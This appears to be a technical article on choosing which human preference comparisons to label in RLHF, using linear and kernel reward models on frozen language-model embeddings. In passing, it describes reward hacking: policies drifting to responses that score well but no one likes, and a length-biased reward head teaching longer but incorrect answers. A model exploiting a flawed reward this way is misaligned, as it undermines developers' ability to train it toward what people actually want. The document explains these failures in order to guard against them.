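# Active selection of human comparisons for RLHF, using linear and kernel reward models on frozen language model embeddings

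## Pairwise preference labels and the cost of collecting them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as clarity, tact or usefulness. People can often pick the better of two answers even if they could not write an ideal one. The method needs thousands of these judgements, and each one costs money.

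Active preference optimization aims to use fewer human judgements by choosing which pairs of responses people see. Much of this work puts a simple reward model, often just a weighted sum, on top of a language model whose weights stay fixed. Refitting the reward model on new judgements takes little compute, and researchers can calculate how uncertain its predictions are for any pair they have not yet shown to anyone.

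### From comparisons to a trained model

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers then collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a labeller's judgement of which response is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the open dataset PRISM. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that this might have changed. The person preferred the second answer.

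The next step is to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation has nearly everything a reinforcement learning problem needs except the reward. The state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or piece of a word), and the result of each action is known exactly. Developers therefore have to estimate the reward from data. They usually build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score.

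The last step improves the policy, which is the language model in training. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL term penalizes the policy for drifting from π_ref, and τ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that drifts far enough can produce responses that score well but that no labeller would like.

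A simpler alternative is to leave the policy unchanged, draw several responses to each prompt, score them all and return the highest-scoring one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Labellers give choices and the reward model gives numbers, so something has to connect the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

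P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Labellers prefer the first response 73% of the time when its reward is 1 higher than the second's, 95% of the time when it is 3 higher, and 50% of the time when the rewards are equal.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the collected labels most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the average log-loss, which for each comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the model gives the first response a reward 1 higher than the second, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller prefers the first and 1.31 when the labeller prefers the second. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69 either way. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself.

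A reward model may predict 50% because the two responses are equally good, in which case no number of further labels will produce a clear winner. It may also predict 50% because it was trained on too few comparisons to tell the responses apart, in which case a few more labels would show which is better. The predicted probability is the same in both cases, so a selection rule needs a separate measure of the model's uncertainty.

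Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much information one comparison adds about a linear reward model. It multiplies p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other, by a term that grows with the distance between the two responses' embeddings (the vectors of numbers a language model computes for each prompt and response). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.20 at 73% and under 0.05 at 95%. Comparisons with p near 50% are therefore the most informative, but only if the responses differ in some way the embedding captures. Two nearly identical responses also produce a prediction near 50%, but labeling them adds almost no information.

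The model makes the simplifying assumptions that all labellers share one reward function and that their error rate falls to zero as the gap in reward between two responses widens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaces the second assumption when fitting its reward models. It assumes that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is.

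### Choosing what to label

Active learning uses what a model has learned so far to choose which examples to label next. In RLHF, a rule scores each candidate comparison by how useful its label would be, and people label the highest-scoring comparisons. The baseline is random sampling, which needs no extra computation.

The 2017 paper also introduced active selection to RLHF with deep networks. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, used each model to predict the winner, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If a fraction p of the models picks the first clip, the variance of these binary predictions is p(1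 − p) (*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2023). With three models, the variance can only be 0 or 2/9, so it ranks pairs very coarsely. Christiano and colleagues compared the rule with random selection using simulated labels, with 700 for each robot task (averaged over five runs) and 5,500 for most Atari games (averaged over three). They called their rule "a crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. According to the later thesis *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, whether selection helps depends heavily on the task. Some work still uses ensemble disagreement, including *AERO* (2026).

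The source of the candidate comparisons greatly affects what a selection rule can do. In the simplest case, a fixed pool, all the prompts and response pairs exist before labelling starts, and the rule can score every one of them, in parallel if needed. But the rule cannot select a comparison that the pool does not contain, and a pool sampled from one model can lack responses that many people prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on everyday prompts, sampling sets of four responses from the same model. In 60–80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values, or none put security first, although many people in the paper's five-country survey preferred such answers. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%.

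In other projects the policy generates the candidates while it trains, so the comparisons cover the kind of text it currently writes. Lambert regards this as particularly important for RLHF. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their labels at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on indefinitely. The drawback of generating fresh candidates is that the policy has to write, and the reward model has to score, many responses that no person will see.

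Comparisons can also arrive as a stream, for example from the users of a chatbot. The selection rule then handles one comparison at a time, either sending it to a labeller or skipping it for good. It cannot rank a comparison against others that have not arrived, so it needs a threshold for how uncertain the reward model must be before a comparison is sent. If the threshold is too low, the label budget runs out early, and if it is too high, some of the budget goes unused.

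### Saving labels is not saving computation

All of these rules use extra computation to save labels, which is worthwhile only if labels are the main expense. In 2017 the two costs were similar. Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of an Atari experiment at about $25 and the labour for 5,000 labels at about $36, at the US minimum wage. They concluded that there was little left to gain from saving labels.

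For language models, the figures in *Balancing the Budget* (2025) imply that a human label now costs thousands of times as much as training on it. The paper puts a label at $0.50–1.00. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rents for $1.75 an hour, or roughly $0.0002 per example. (The paper gives $0.00001, which does not follow from its own inputs.) This comparison somewhat understates the cost of computation because it leaves out reinforcement learning, where the policy has to generate new text repeatedly. Sun and van der Schaar say that computing costs are prohibitive enough to hold back open research, and choosing labels better would not reduce the part of those costs that comes from reinforcement learning.

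Selecting pairs also takes computation. On simulated control tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) compared uniform sampling with a rule that picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The rule did only modestly better than uniform sampling, which doesn't require scoring a pool. A frozen language model reduces this overhead because it has to process each response only once, and the selection rule can then work on the stored vectors.

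### What people charge

Most of the cost of a comparison is the labeller's time, which depends on how much there is to read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an open reward-model project, estimated the cost per pair for its team of fewer than 20 trained annotators. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators, excluding breaks. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed people comparing two long answers to deliberately difficult queries.

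| Source | What the labeller judged | Time per comparison | Price per comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues | two clips of 1–2 seconds | 3–5 seconds | under $0.01 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | two responses | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10–0.70 |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | responses in a conversation | 56–57 seconds | not given |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | two long responses | 419 seconds | not given |
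| Lambert | general figure for 2026 | not given | about $1 to over $10 |

Wages account for much of this spread. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, paid crowdworkers £9 an hour, or about $12. At that rate, 57 seconds of work costs 19 cents and 419 seconds costs $1.40. Fees, specialist pay and quality checks add to these costs.

Research on selection usually states the budget, T, as a number of comparisons. This is only a rough measure of cost, because labelling times can vary thirtyfold within one project. A selection rule that favours long or closely matched pairs, which take longer to label, could halve the number of labels but save much less than half the money.

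Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000, which at his prices would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. A rule that waits for each answer before choosing the next comparison does not fit that schedule, so in practice a selection rule has to choose thousands of comparisons at a time.

Recent open datasets are of about this size. Zhang and colleagues released 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each one, for a total of at least 121,000 judgements. The team discarded comparisons on which the annotators disagreed strongly, and it did not train reward models on those that averaged out to a tie. Such ties are close to coin flips under the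 Bradley–Terry model, and they cost as much as any other label.

### How far AI labels have replaced people

A language model can also label comparisons, usually for far less. Lambert puts the price below one cent per comparison with GPT-4o, now an old model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, against 8.3 cents for a human label. The saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates 36 cents per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, not far below the £0.41 for three crowdworkers together. Both studies labelled single texts, so their prices are only a guide to what comparisons would cost.

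Some open projects now automate most of the curation. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. The number people verified was probably well below 500,000, which would have taken over three years at the team's pace of 2,000–3,000 annotations a week. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs hardly improved performance. A curated set of 290,000 was enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion.

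Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that the mix of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that the leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models for the task. Lambert's rule of thumb suggests why. Human labels are noisy but have little bias, and the noise averages out as more labels are collected. AI labels are consistent but share the same biases, which collecting more labels does not remove.

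Adding a small share of human labels to AI labels can make a reward model much more accurate. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labeled all the comparisons first, and people then labeled a selected subset. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, human labels on 6% of the data raised the reward model's test accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Choosing which comparisons to send to people is the same problem as active selection from a pool, except that the comparisons not chosen keep their AI labels.

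## Fitting a linear reward model on frozen embeddings

In most preference datasets each response appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate a separate score for it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 models from 1.7 million human comparisons, so each model took part in about 26,000. Estimating N scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a reward-modelling dataset with N responses has only about N/2. Even with enough comparisons, a table of scores could not predict the score of a new response.

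Sports statisticians had the same difficulty with new teams, so they predicted a team's strength from facts about it, such as its line-up or funding. In 1973 Springall assumed strength was a weighted sum of such facts, which turns the Bradley–Terry model into ordinary logistic regression. For text, the embedding can replace those facts.

### The procedure

Write φ(x, y) for the embedding of response y to prompt x, a vector of d numbers. The linear head is a vector θ of d weights, and the reward is the dot product θᵀφ(x, y). Fitting it takes four steps:

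1. Run each prompt and response through the frozen language model once and store the embedding.
2. For each comparison, compute the difference vector z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂).
3. Collect labels for some of the comparisons, with ℓ = 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and ℓ = 0 otherwise.
4. Find the θ that minimises the log-loss plus a penalty on large weights:

L(θ) = −Σ [ℓ log σ(zᵀθ) + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − σ(zᵀθ))] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

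This is regularised logistic regression with z as the input, and any statistics package can fit it. The only default that needs to change is the intercept. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) leaves it out because only differences between rewards matter. An intercept would represent a preference for whichever response comes first.

The penalty is necessary because an embedding usually has more dimensions than there are labels, at least early on. Some θ then predicts every label correctly, and doubling that θ lowers the loss, so the unpenalised weights grow without limit. Suppose d = 2 and labellers preferred the first response in all four comparisons, each with z = (1, 0). The first weight goes to infinity without a penalty, but with λ = 1 it is 1.04, and the model predicts that the first response wins 74% of the time.

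Subtracting the two embeddings removes any component that depends on the prompt alone. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. Labels on same-prompt comparisons therefore give no information about whether a good answer to one prompt should score higher than a good answer to another. This is harmless when the reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt. The regression works just as well on responses to different prompts, and Sun et al. (2024) argue that such comparisons can improve the reward model.

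### Which embedding to store

The published experiments use small language models. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,048-dimensional embeddings from Gemma-2B, even for responses that larger models wrote. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. A larger model might well give better embeddings, but neither paper tests this.

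The data used to train the encoder before its weights are frozen also matters. In one experiment in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the preferred responses in the training set, then used it as the encoder. Its embeddings may have carried information about the preferences before the head was trained on any labels. A team starting a new labelling project would not have that advantage.

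Embeddings usually come from the last hidden layer, just before the layer that predicts the next token. These embeddings suit next-token prediction, and Sun and colleagues see considerable room for embeddings designed for rewards. A team can also store embeddings from several earlier layers, which takes disk space but no extra passes through the model, and compare them on its first few hundred labels.

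A language model computes one vector per token, and pooling reduces these to one vector per response. A common choice is the last token's vector, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector depends on the whole text. Another option is to average the vectors of the response's tokens. The average should exclude the prompt's tokens. Their vectors are the same for both responses, but they make up a larger share of the average when the response is short, so including them would make z partly measure a difference in length.

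The scale of the embeddings affects both the fit and the uncertainty. Das and colleagues assume embeddings of length at most 1, and Zhao and Jun assume the same of z. Multiplying the embeddings by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100, so a value of λ that works for one model may be badly wrong for another. Subtracting the average embedding from each one has no effect, because the average cancels in z. Rescaling every z to length 1 is a mistake, because it makes two nearly identical responses look as different as any other pair.

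Vector lengths can also favour some kinds of text. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) selects comparisons using the language model's gradients, which tend to be smaller for longer texts. It rescales the gradients to length 1 so that its selection rule does not favour short responses. Plotting embedding length against response length can show whether embeddings have a similar effect.

The reason to reduce the number of dimensions is more statistical than computational. With d = 2,048, 500 labels can give information about at most 500 directions, and in the other 1,548 the head depends entirely on the penalty. The computational saving is modest because the information matrix has d² entries, which take 34 megabytes for d = 2,048 and about 540 for d = 8,192. Random projection, which Lin and colleagues use on gradients, multiplies each embedding by a random matrix and approximately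 preserves dot products, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the pool varies most, but those may mostly reflect topic, and the quality that labellers judge could lie in a direction in which the pool varies little.

### The information matrix and the confidence width

The information matrix adds up what the labelled comparisons have measured:

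H = Σ σ̇(zᵀθ̂) z zᵀ + λI

Here θ̂ is the fitted head, I is the identity matrix, and σ̇ is the derivative of the logistic function. This derivative equals p(1 − p), the factor from the previous section that is largest when the model predicts 50%. Each labelled comparison adds to H in the direction of its z. H is the second derivative of the loss L, so it measures how quickly L increases as θ moves away from θ̂ in each direction.

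The confidence width of a comparison is

w(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Shen and colleagues interpret the same matrix in Bayesian terms. If each weight has a normal prior with variance 1/λ, H⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the weights given the labels, and the width is roughly the standard deviation of the reward difference.

Take d = 2, λ = 1 and θ̂ = 0. Before any labels, H is the identity matrix and every z of length 1 has width 1. Now label four comparisons with z = (1, 0). The model predicts 50% for each, so each adds 0.25 to the first entry of H:

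H = diag(1 + 4 × 0.25, 1) = diag(2, 1)

The width along (1, 0) falls to √(1/2) = 0.71. It is still 1 along (0, 1), because none of the four comparisons differed in that direction. A comparison that differs equally in both directions, z = (0.71, 0.71), has width 0.87. A rule that picks the comparison with the largest width would choose (0, 1) next. The width along any one direction shrinks slowly, and bringing it down to 0.1 along (1, 0) takes 396 labels.

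The answers affect H only through θ̂. If all four labellers preferred the first response, refitting moves θ̂ to (1.04, 0) and each label's contribution drops from 0.25 to 0.19, so the width along (1, 0) rises from 0.71 to 0.75. If the model had given one response a 95% chance of being preferred in those comparisons, the four labels would have reduced the width only to 0.92.

Das and colleagues drop the factor σ̇ in their practical algorithm and use V = Σ z zᵀ + λI, which does not change when θ̂ does. Without σ̇, a comparison with an obvious winner gets as much weight as a close one. In the example, V = diag(5, 1) and the width along (1, 0) is 0.45.

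### From widths to confidence intervals

The width limits how wrong a predicted reward difference can be. If θ* is the true head, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|zᵀ(θ* − θ̂)| ≤ w(z) · ‖θ* − θ̂‖_H, where ‖v‖_H = √(vᵀHv)

The second factor, the distance between the true and fitted weights, is the same for every comparison, so a selection rule that only ranks comparisons can ignore it and use w(z) alone. Das and colleagues prove that after t labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, this distance is at most a constant times S^(3/2)·√(d log(St/d) + log(t/δ)), where S is an upper bound on the length of θ*.

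Calculating an actual interval is harder. Zhao and Jun use a 2021 theorem that multiplies the width by 2.4·√log(2(2 + m)/δ), where m is the number of distinct difference vectors among the labelled comparisons. With m = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the interval extends about eight widths either side of the prediction. The theorem applies only if earlier labels weren't used to choose which comparisons to label next, so it doesn't cover adaptive selection. Zhao and Jun's first algorithm avoids this problem by collecting fresh labels for all the chosen comparisons at the end and fitting the head to those.

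The theorem also requires the squared width of every labelled comparison to be below 1/γ, where γ = 64(d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ)). The matrix in this theorem has no λI term, so the squared widths of the labelled comparisons, each weighted by σ̇, always add up to d. Since σ̇ is at most 0.25, keeping all the squared widths below 1/γ takes at least 4dγ labels. For d = 2,048 that is nearly two billion labels, however the comparisons are chosen. At any realistic budget, the width is useful for ranking comparisons, but this theorem does not give a valid interval from it.

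### Updating the head one label at a time

A new label adds one term to H, so there is no need to invert the matrix again. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly:

H⁻¹ ← H⁻¹ − σ̇ (H⁻¹z)(H⁻¹z)ᵀ / (1 + σ̇ w(z)²)

In the example, a fifth label on (0, 1) reduces the width in that direction from 1 to 0.89. The formula uses z and the model's prediction but not the labeller's answer, so a rule can calculate how much a comparison will narrow the widths before anyone judges it.

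The weights are more awkward, because an exact refit goes through all the old labels again. A one-pass method uses each label once and then discards it. Li, Qian and colleagues developed one for RLHF in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025), and according to Zhao and Jun they also choose comparisons by their width. A simple update of this kind, applied after H has been updated, is

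θ̂ ← θ̂ + H⁻¹z (ℓ − σ(zᵀθ̂))

The last factor is the gap between the label and the predicted probability, so surprising labels move the weights further. H⁻¹ makes the steps smaller in directions that many labels have already measured. After four labels on (1, 0), all for the first response, this update gives a weight of 1.02, compared with 1.04 for the exact fit.

One-pass updating is most useful when labels arrive one at a time. With weekly batches, refitting a linear head from scratch is fast enough that the approximation has no benefit.

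### What freezing the embeddings buys

With frozen embeddings, the loss is convex and has a single minimum, so the random seed and learning rate do not affect the final head. This helps when comparing selection rules, because differences between training runs can hide a small gain. However, much of this stability may not depend on convexity. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that decision trees and small neural networks on frozen embeddings also varied much less between runs than fine-tuned language models.

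A linear head also lets one calculate its uncertainty directly. This requires only that the last layer is linear. Shen and colleagues apply the same formulas to the last layer of a neural network, treating its input features as known. The resulting estimate leaves out any uncertainty about the features themselves, as does H on frozen embeddings.

Computing each embedding only once saves a great deal of time. Sun and colleagues timed training on 10,000 examples plus evaluation on 4,000:

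| Reward model | On a CPU | On a Tesla V100 GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted decision trees (LightGBM) on embeddings | 8 seconds | not given |
| Three-layer neural network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA (small added matrices) | not given | 79 minutes |

Training and evaluating 12,000 small models took under a day on one CPU server. The saving is even larger for evaluation. A typical test that picks the best of 500 responses per prompt takes 6 million passes through a fine-tuned reward model, or over 100 GPU hours if the model has 2 billion parameters. With stored embeddings, the same test takes about a minute.

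This saves little money for a company paying for human labels, though. Refitting Gemma-2B after each of 20 batches would take about 26 GPU hours, or $46 at the rental price quoted earlier, which is far less than the cost of 10,000 labels. The speed matters more to researchers, who need hundreds of repeated runs to tell two selection rules apart, and to anyone who wants to refit after every label.

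The saving also depends on having a fixed pool. Sun and colleagues note that when the same model writes the responses, it produces their embeddings without extra computation. But a policy's embeddings change as it trains, so keeping them comparable requires a frozen copy of the model, which has to process every new response separately.

Fitting fewer parameters should take fewer labels. A linear head on Gemma-2B embeddings has 2,048 weights, the three-layer network has just under 600,000, and the fine-tuned reward models in the literature have between 3 million and 3 billion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide, because a penalty or early stopping can keep a large model from overfitting. Even 2,048 weights are too many to fit to a few hundred labels without a penalty.

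Another advantage of frozen embeddings is that a comparison labelled in the first week has the same z in the sixth. Only its factor σ̇ changes when the head is refitted, and recomputing that takes little compute. If the encoder is training, every old z is out of date after each update. The labels are still good, and re-embedding 10,000 comparisons takes only 20,000 forward passes. The bigger problem is that comparisons chosen to cover the old embedding space evenly may leave gaps in the new one.

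Many of the theorems in this field assume a fixed feature map. Zhao and Jun give this as a reason for freezing Gemma 2, since their bounds on the number of labels would not hold if the features changed. Assuming a linear reward as well makes the bounds much stronger. Das and colleagues prove a bound for their algorithm that shrinks roughly as d/√T, where d is the embedding dimension and T is the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. In their 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network on fixed embeddings also converges, but their bound shrinks roughly as n^(−a/(a + d)), where n is the number of labels and a measures how smooth the reward function is. With a = 4 and d = 2,048, halving that bound takes 2^513 times as many labels. Neural networks do far better than this in practice, so the theorem is little help in choosing a model. The linear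 bounds also hold only if the true reward is a linear function of the embedding.

### Can fine-tuning damage the features?

Zhao and Jun give another reason for freezing the language model, citing *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022). That paper studies what happens when a pretrained network gets a new, randomly initialised head and the whole network is then trained. The lower layers adjust to the head while it is still mostly wrong, which distorts features that were useful before training. Kumar et al. prove that the resulting model can have a high error on data unlike its training set.

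They tested this on image classification. On data from a different distribution than the training data, a linear head on frozen features averaged 66.2% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for full fine-tuning. The linear head was more accurate on eight of the ten datasets, by about 18 points on two of them. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on the other two, which closely resembled the training data.

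Reward models face this kind of shift throughout reinforcement learning because the policy drifts. Active selection adds another shift, because the labelled comparisons are deliberately unlike the pool as a whole. If the image results carry over to text, a frozen encoder should be safer than its accuracy on ordinary test data suggests.

But the best method in the paper does train the features, by fitting the linear head first and then fine-tuning the whole model. It averaged 68.9% on the shifted data and matched or beat both alternatives on all ten datasets. On ordinary test data it averaged 85.7%, about one point better than plain fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning starts with a good head, the lower layers don't have to adapt to a bad one. The paper therefore supports fitting a linear head as a first step, which is weaker support than Zhao and Jun need. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* describes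 a middle course that trains only selected parts of the model, such as its prefixes or embedding layers.

This suggests that a labelling team can choose comparisons with a linear head on frozen embeddings while labels are coming in, then fine-tune a full reward model from that head once the budget is spent. The comparisons that suit the linear head may not suit the fine-tuned model.

### How accurate are small models on frozen embeddings?

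Das and colleagues defend the linear assumption by arguing that reward models normally end in a linear layer, but they concede that in practice "one needs to train the encoder", and they extend their theory to more general models. Lin and colleagues call linear rewards a restrictive assumption that may not hold for language models. They also object to choosing data with a separate reward model, because this doesn't take into account the language model that the data will train.

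The 2025 study by Sun and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They took prompts from Anthropic-HH, a dataset with separate collections for helpfulness and harmlessness, and had three language models write ten responses to each. An existing reward model, with added noise, supplied the labels. They varied the number of labels from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to about 45%. They compared small models on frozen Gemma-2B embeddings with fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-2B reward models.

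The small models beat fine-tuned GPT-2 in every setting. They matched or beat fine-tuned Gemma-2B when labels were few or very noisy, and they kept up with it on harmlessness throughout. Gemma-2B was ahead on helpfulness, and it gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

Label noise has much the same effect as having fewer labels. If a fraction e of labels is wrong at random, the number of labels needed for a given precision grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². By this rule, 10,000 labels with a 45% error rate give about the same precision as 120 with a 5% error rate. This is only approximate, because the simulated errors were more common on close comparisons. The results therefore fit a simple account in which frozen embeddings help the reward model when the labels provide little information and limit it when they provide a lot.

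This is encouraging for active selection, which matters most when the budget is small. But the result may not hold for a linear head trained on human labels. The small models were decision trees and three-layer networks, both of which can fit curved functions, so a linear head might do worse. The labels also came from another language model, whose judgements may be easier to recover from a language model's embeddings than a person's would be. Zhao and Jun fit a linear head to human preferences, also from Anthropic-HH, but they use it to compare selection rules and do not fine-tune a reward model alongside it. It is still unclear from these studies how much less accurate a linear head is than a fine-tuned reward model on human labels.

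Sun and colleagues expect the case for frozen embeddings to weaken over time and accept that it may hold only for a limited period. Deep learning has usually done best when all the layers train together, and falling computing costs make that easier to afford.

### When the embedding lacks what people care about

The uncertainty calculations so far all assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. If it isn't, the model is misspecified, and the estimated uncertainty can shrink to almost nothing while the error stays large.

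Suppose an embedding records only the length of a response, and labellers care only about whether the response is correct. In every comparison the first response is one unit longer, so z = 1. The longer response is correct in half of the comparisons, where its true reward is 2 higher, and wrong in the rest, where its true reward is 2 lower. Labellers choose it 88% of the time when it is correct and 12% of the time when it is wrong, which averages to 50%, so the fitted weight settles near 0. After 400 labels with λ = 1 the width is 0.10, so the model predicts a tie with high confidence for every comparison, although the true rewards always differ by 2.

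A selection rule based on the width would stop selecting these comparisons, which is right for this head because more labels would not improve it. However, a narrow width is not evidence that the two responses are equally good.

The fitted weight also depends on the mix of comparisons. If the longer response is correct in 80% of them, labellers choose it 73% of the time and the weight approaches 0.99. The head then rewards length, so a policy trained on it would learn to write longer answers whether or not they were correct.

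Because of this dependence, active selection can give a misspecified model a worse fit to the pool than random sampling would, and collecting more labels with the same rule will not fix it. A correctly specified model does not have this problem, since any selection rule that covers all the directions leads to the same θ* given enough labels. A misspecified model instead converges to the best fit to the labelled comparisons, which matches the best fit to the pool when those comparisons are sampled at random.

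To continue the example, suppose the long but wrong answers mostly belong to an unusual type of prompt, where the responses also differ in other directions. A rule that looks for wide comparisons would then select these prompts more often. If they ended up making up half of the labelled data, the weight on length would fall from 0.99 towards 0. The head from random sampling would pick the correct response in 80% of the pool. The head from active selection, judging by length alone, would do no better than a coin toss. (A weight on length is of course a poor stand-in for correctness, and a policy could exploit it. But on the pool itself, random sampling wins.)

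This failure can have two causes. The embedding may contain the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum cannot use, as when people like longer answers only up to a point. A kernel model or a small neural network on the same embeddings can fix that. Or the embedding may lack the information, in which case the model needs a different embedding or a fine-tuned encoder. Training a linear head, a small network and a fine-tuned model on the same labels helps to tell the two causes apart. If the small network beats the linear head on held-out comparisons, the linear form was at least part of the problem. If only the fine-tuned model does better, the embedding is the more likely cause.

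A more direct check is to have three people judge each comparison for which the head predicts a near-tie with a narrow width. If the two responses are equally good, all three people will agree about 25% of the time. With a true difference of 2, as in the example above, they would agree 69% of the time. Checking 100 comparisons this way takes 300 labels, or 3% of a budget of 10,000.

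## Kernel models and small neural networks on the same embeddings

A linear head cannot fit a preference for longer answers that holds only up to a certain length. It has a single weight for length, so adding 100 words changes the reward by the same amount whether the answer is short or long.

A kernel model can fit such a preference, because it assumes only that similar responses have similar rewards. The kernel k(a, b) measures similarity, where a and b each stand for a prompt with a response. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

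k(a, b) = exp(−‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖² / (2s²))

It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale s determines how quickly it falls.

### Gaussian process rewards

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. As a prior for the reward, it makes the rewards of any set of responses jointly normal with mean 0, and k(a, b) is the covariance of r(a) and r(b). Labels depend only on differences between rewards, so the model needs the covariance between one difference and another. For a comparison of a with a′ and a comparison of b with b′, multiplying out gives

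Cov(r(a) − r(a′), r(b) − r(b′)) = k(a, b) − k(a, b′) − k(a′, b) + k(a′, b′)

The variance of a single reward difference is the special case k(a, a) + k(a′, a′) − 2k(a, a′). If k(a, a) = 1 for every response, the reward difference between two near-identical responses with k = 0.95 has a prior variance of 0.10, or a standard deviation of 0.32. For two dissimilar responses with k = 0.1, the variance is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 1.34. Before any labels are collected, the model assigns a fairly high probability to the near-identical responses having similar rewards, so a rule that selects uncertain pairs will skip them.

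The same formula shows how a kernel handles the length example. Let a short, a medium and a long answer have embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and suppose people prefer the medium one to both of the others. For a linear head, going from short to medium and going from medium to long are the same step, z = 1, so the two reward differences have a correlation of 1 and the head cannot fit both preferences. With a squared exponential kernel and s = 1, the correlation is 0.10, and the model can learn that the first step raises the reward and the second lowers it. With s = 10, the correlation is 0.985 and the model is nearly linear again. A short length scale lets the model learn both steps, but it learns little about long answers from labels on short ones, so it needs labels on both.

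The linear kernel k(a, b) = φ(a)ᵀφ(b)/λ gives back the Bayesian linear model. The covariance between two comparisons becomes zᵀz′/λ, which is what a linear head has when each weight has prior variance 1/λ. After n labels, the variance of a new comparison is approximately

v = v₀ − cᵀ(K + D)⁻¹c

Here v₀ is the new comparison's prior variance, K contains the covariances among the labelled comparisons, c contains their covariances with the new comparison, and D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/σ̇. For a linear kernel, v equals zᵀH⁻¹z, the square of the confidence width, by a standard matrix identity. In the earlier example of four labels on z = (1, 0) with λ = 1, every entry of K is 1 and every diagonal entry of D is 4. This gives v = 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 and a width of 0.71, as before.

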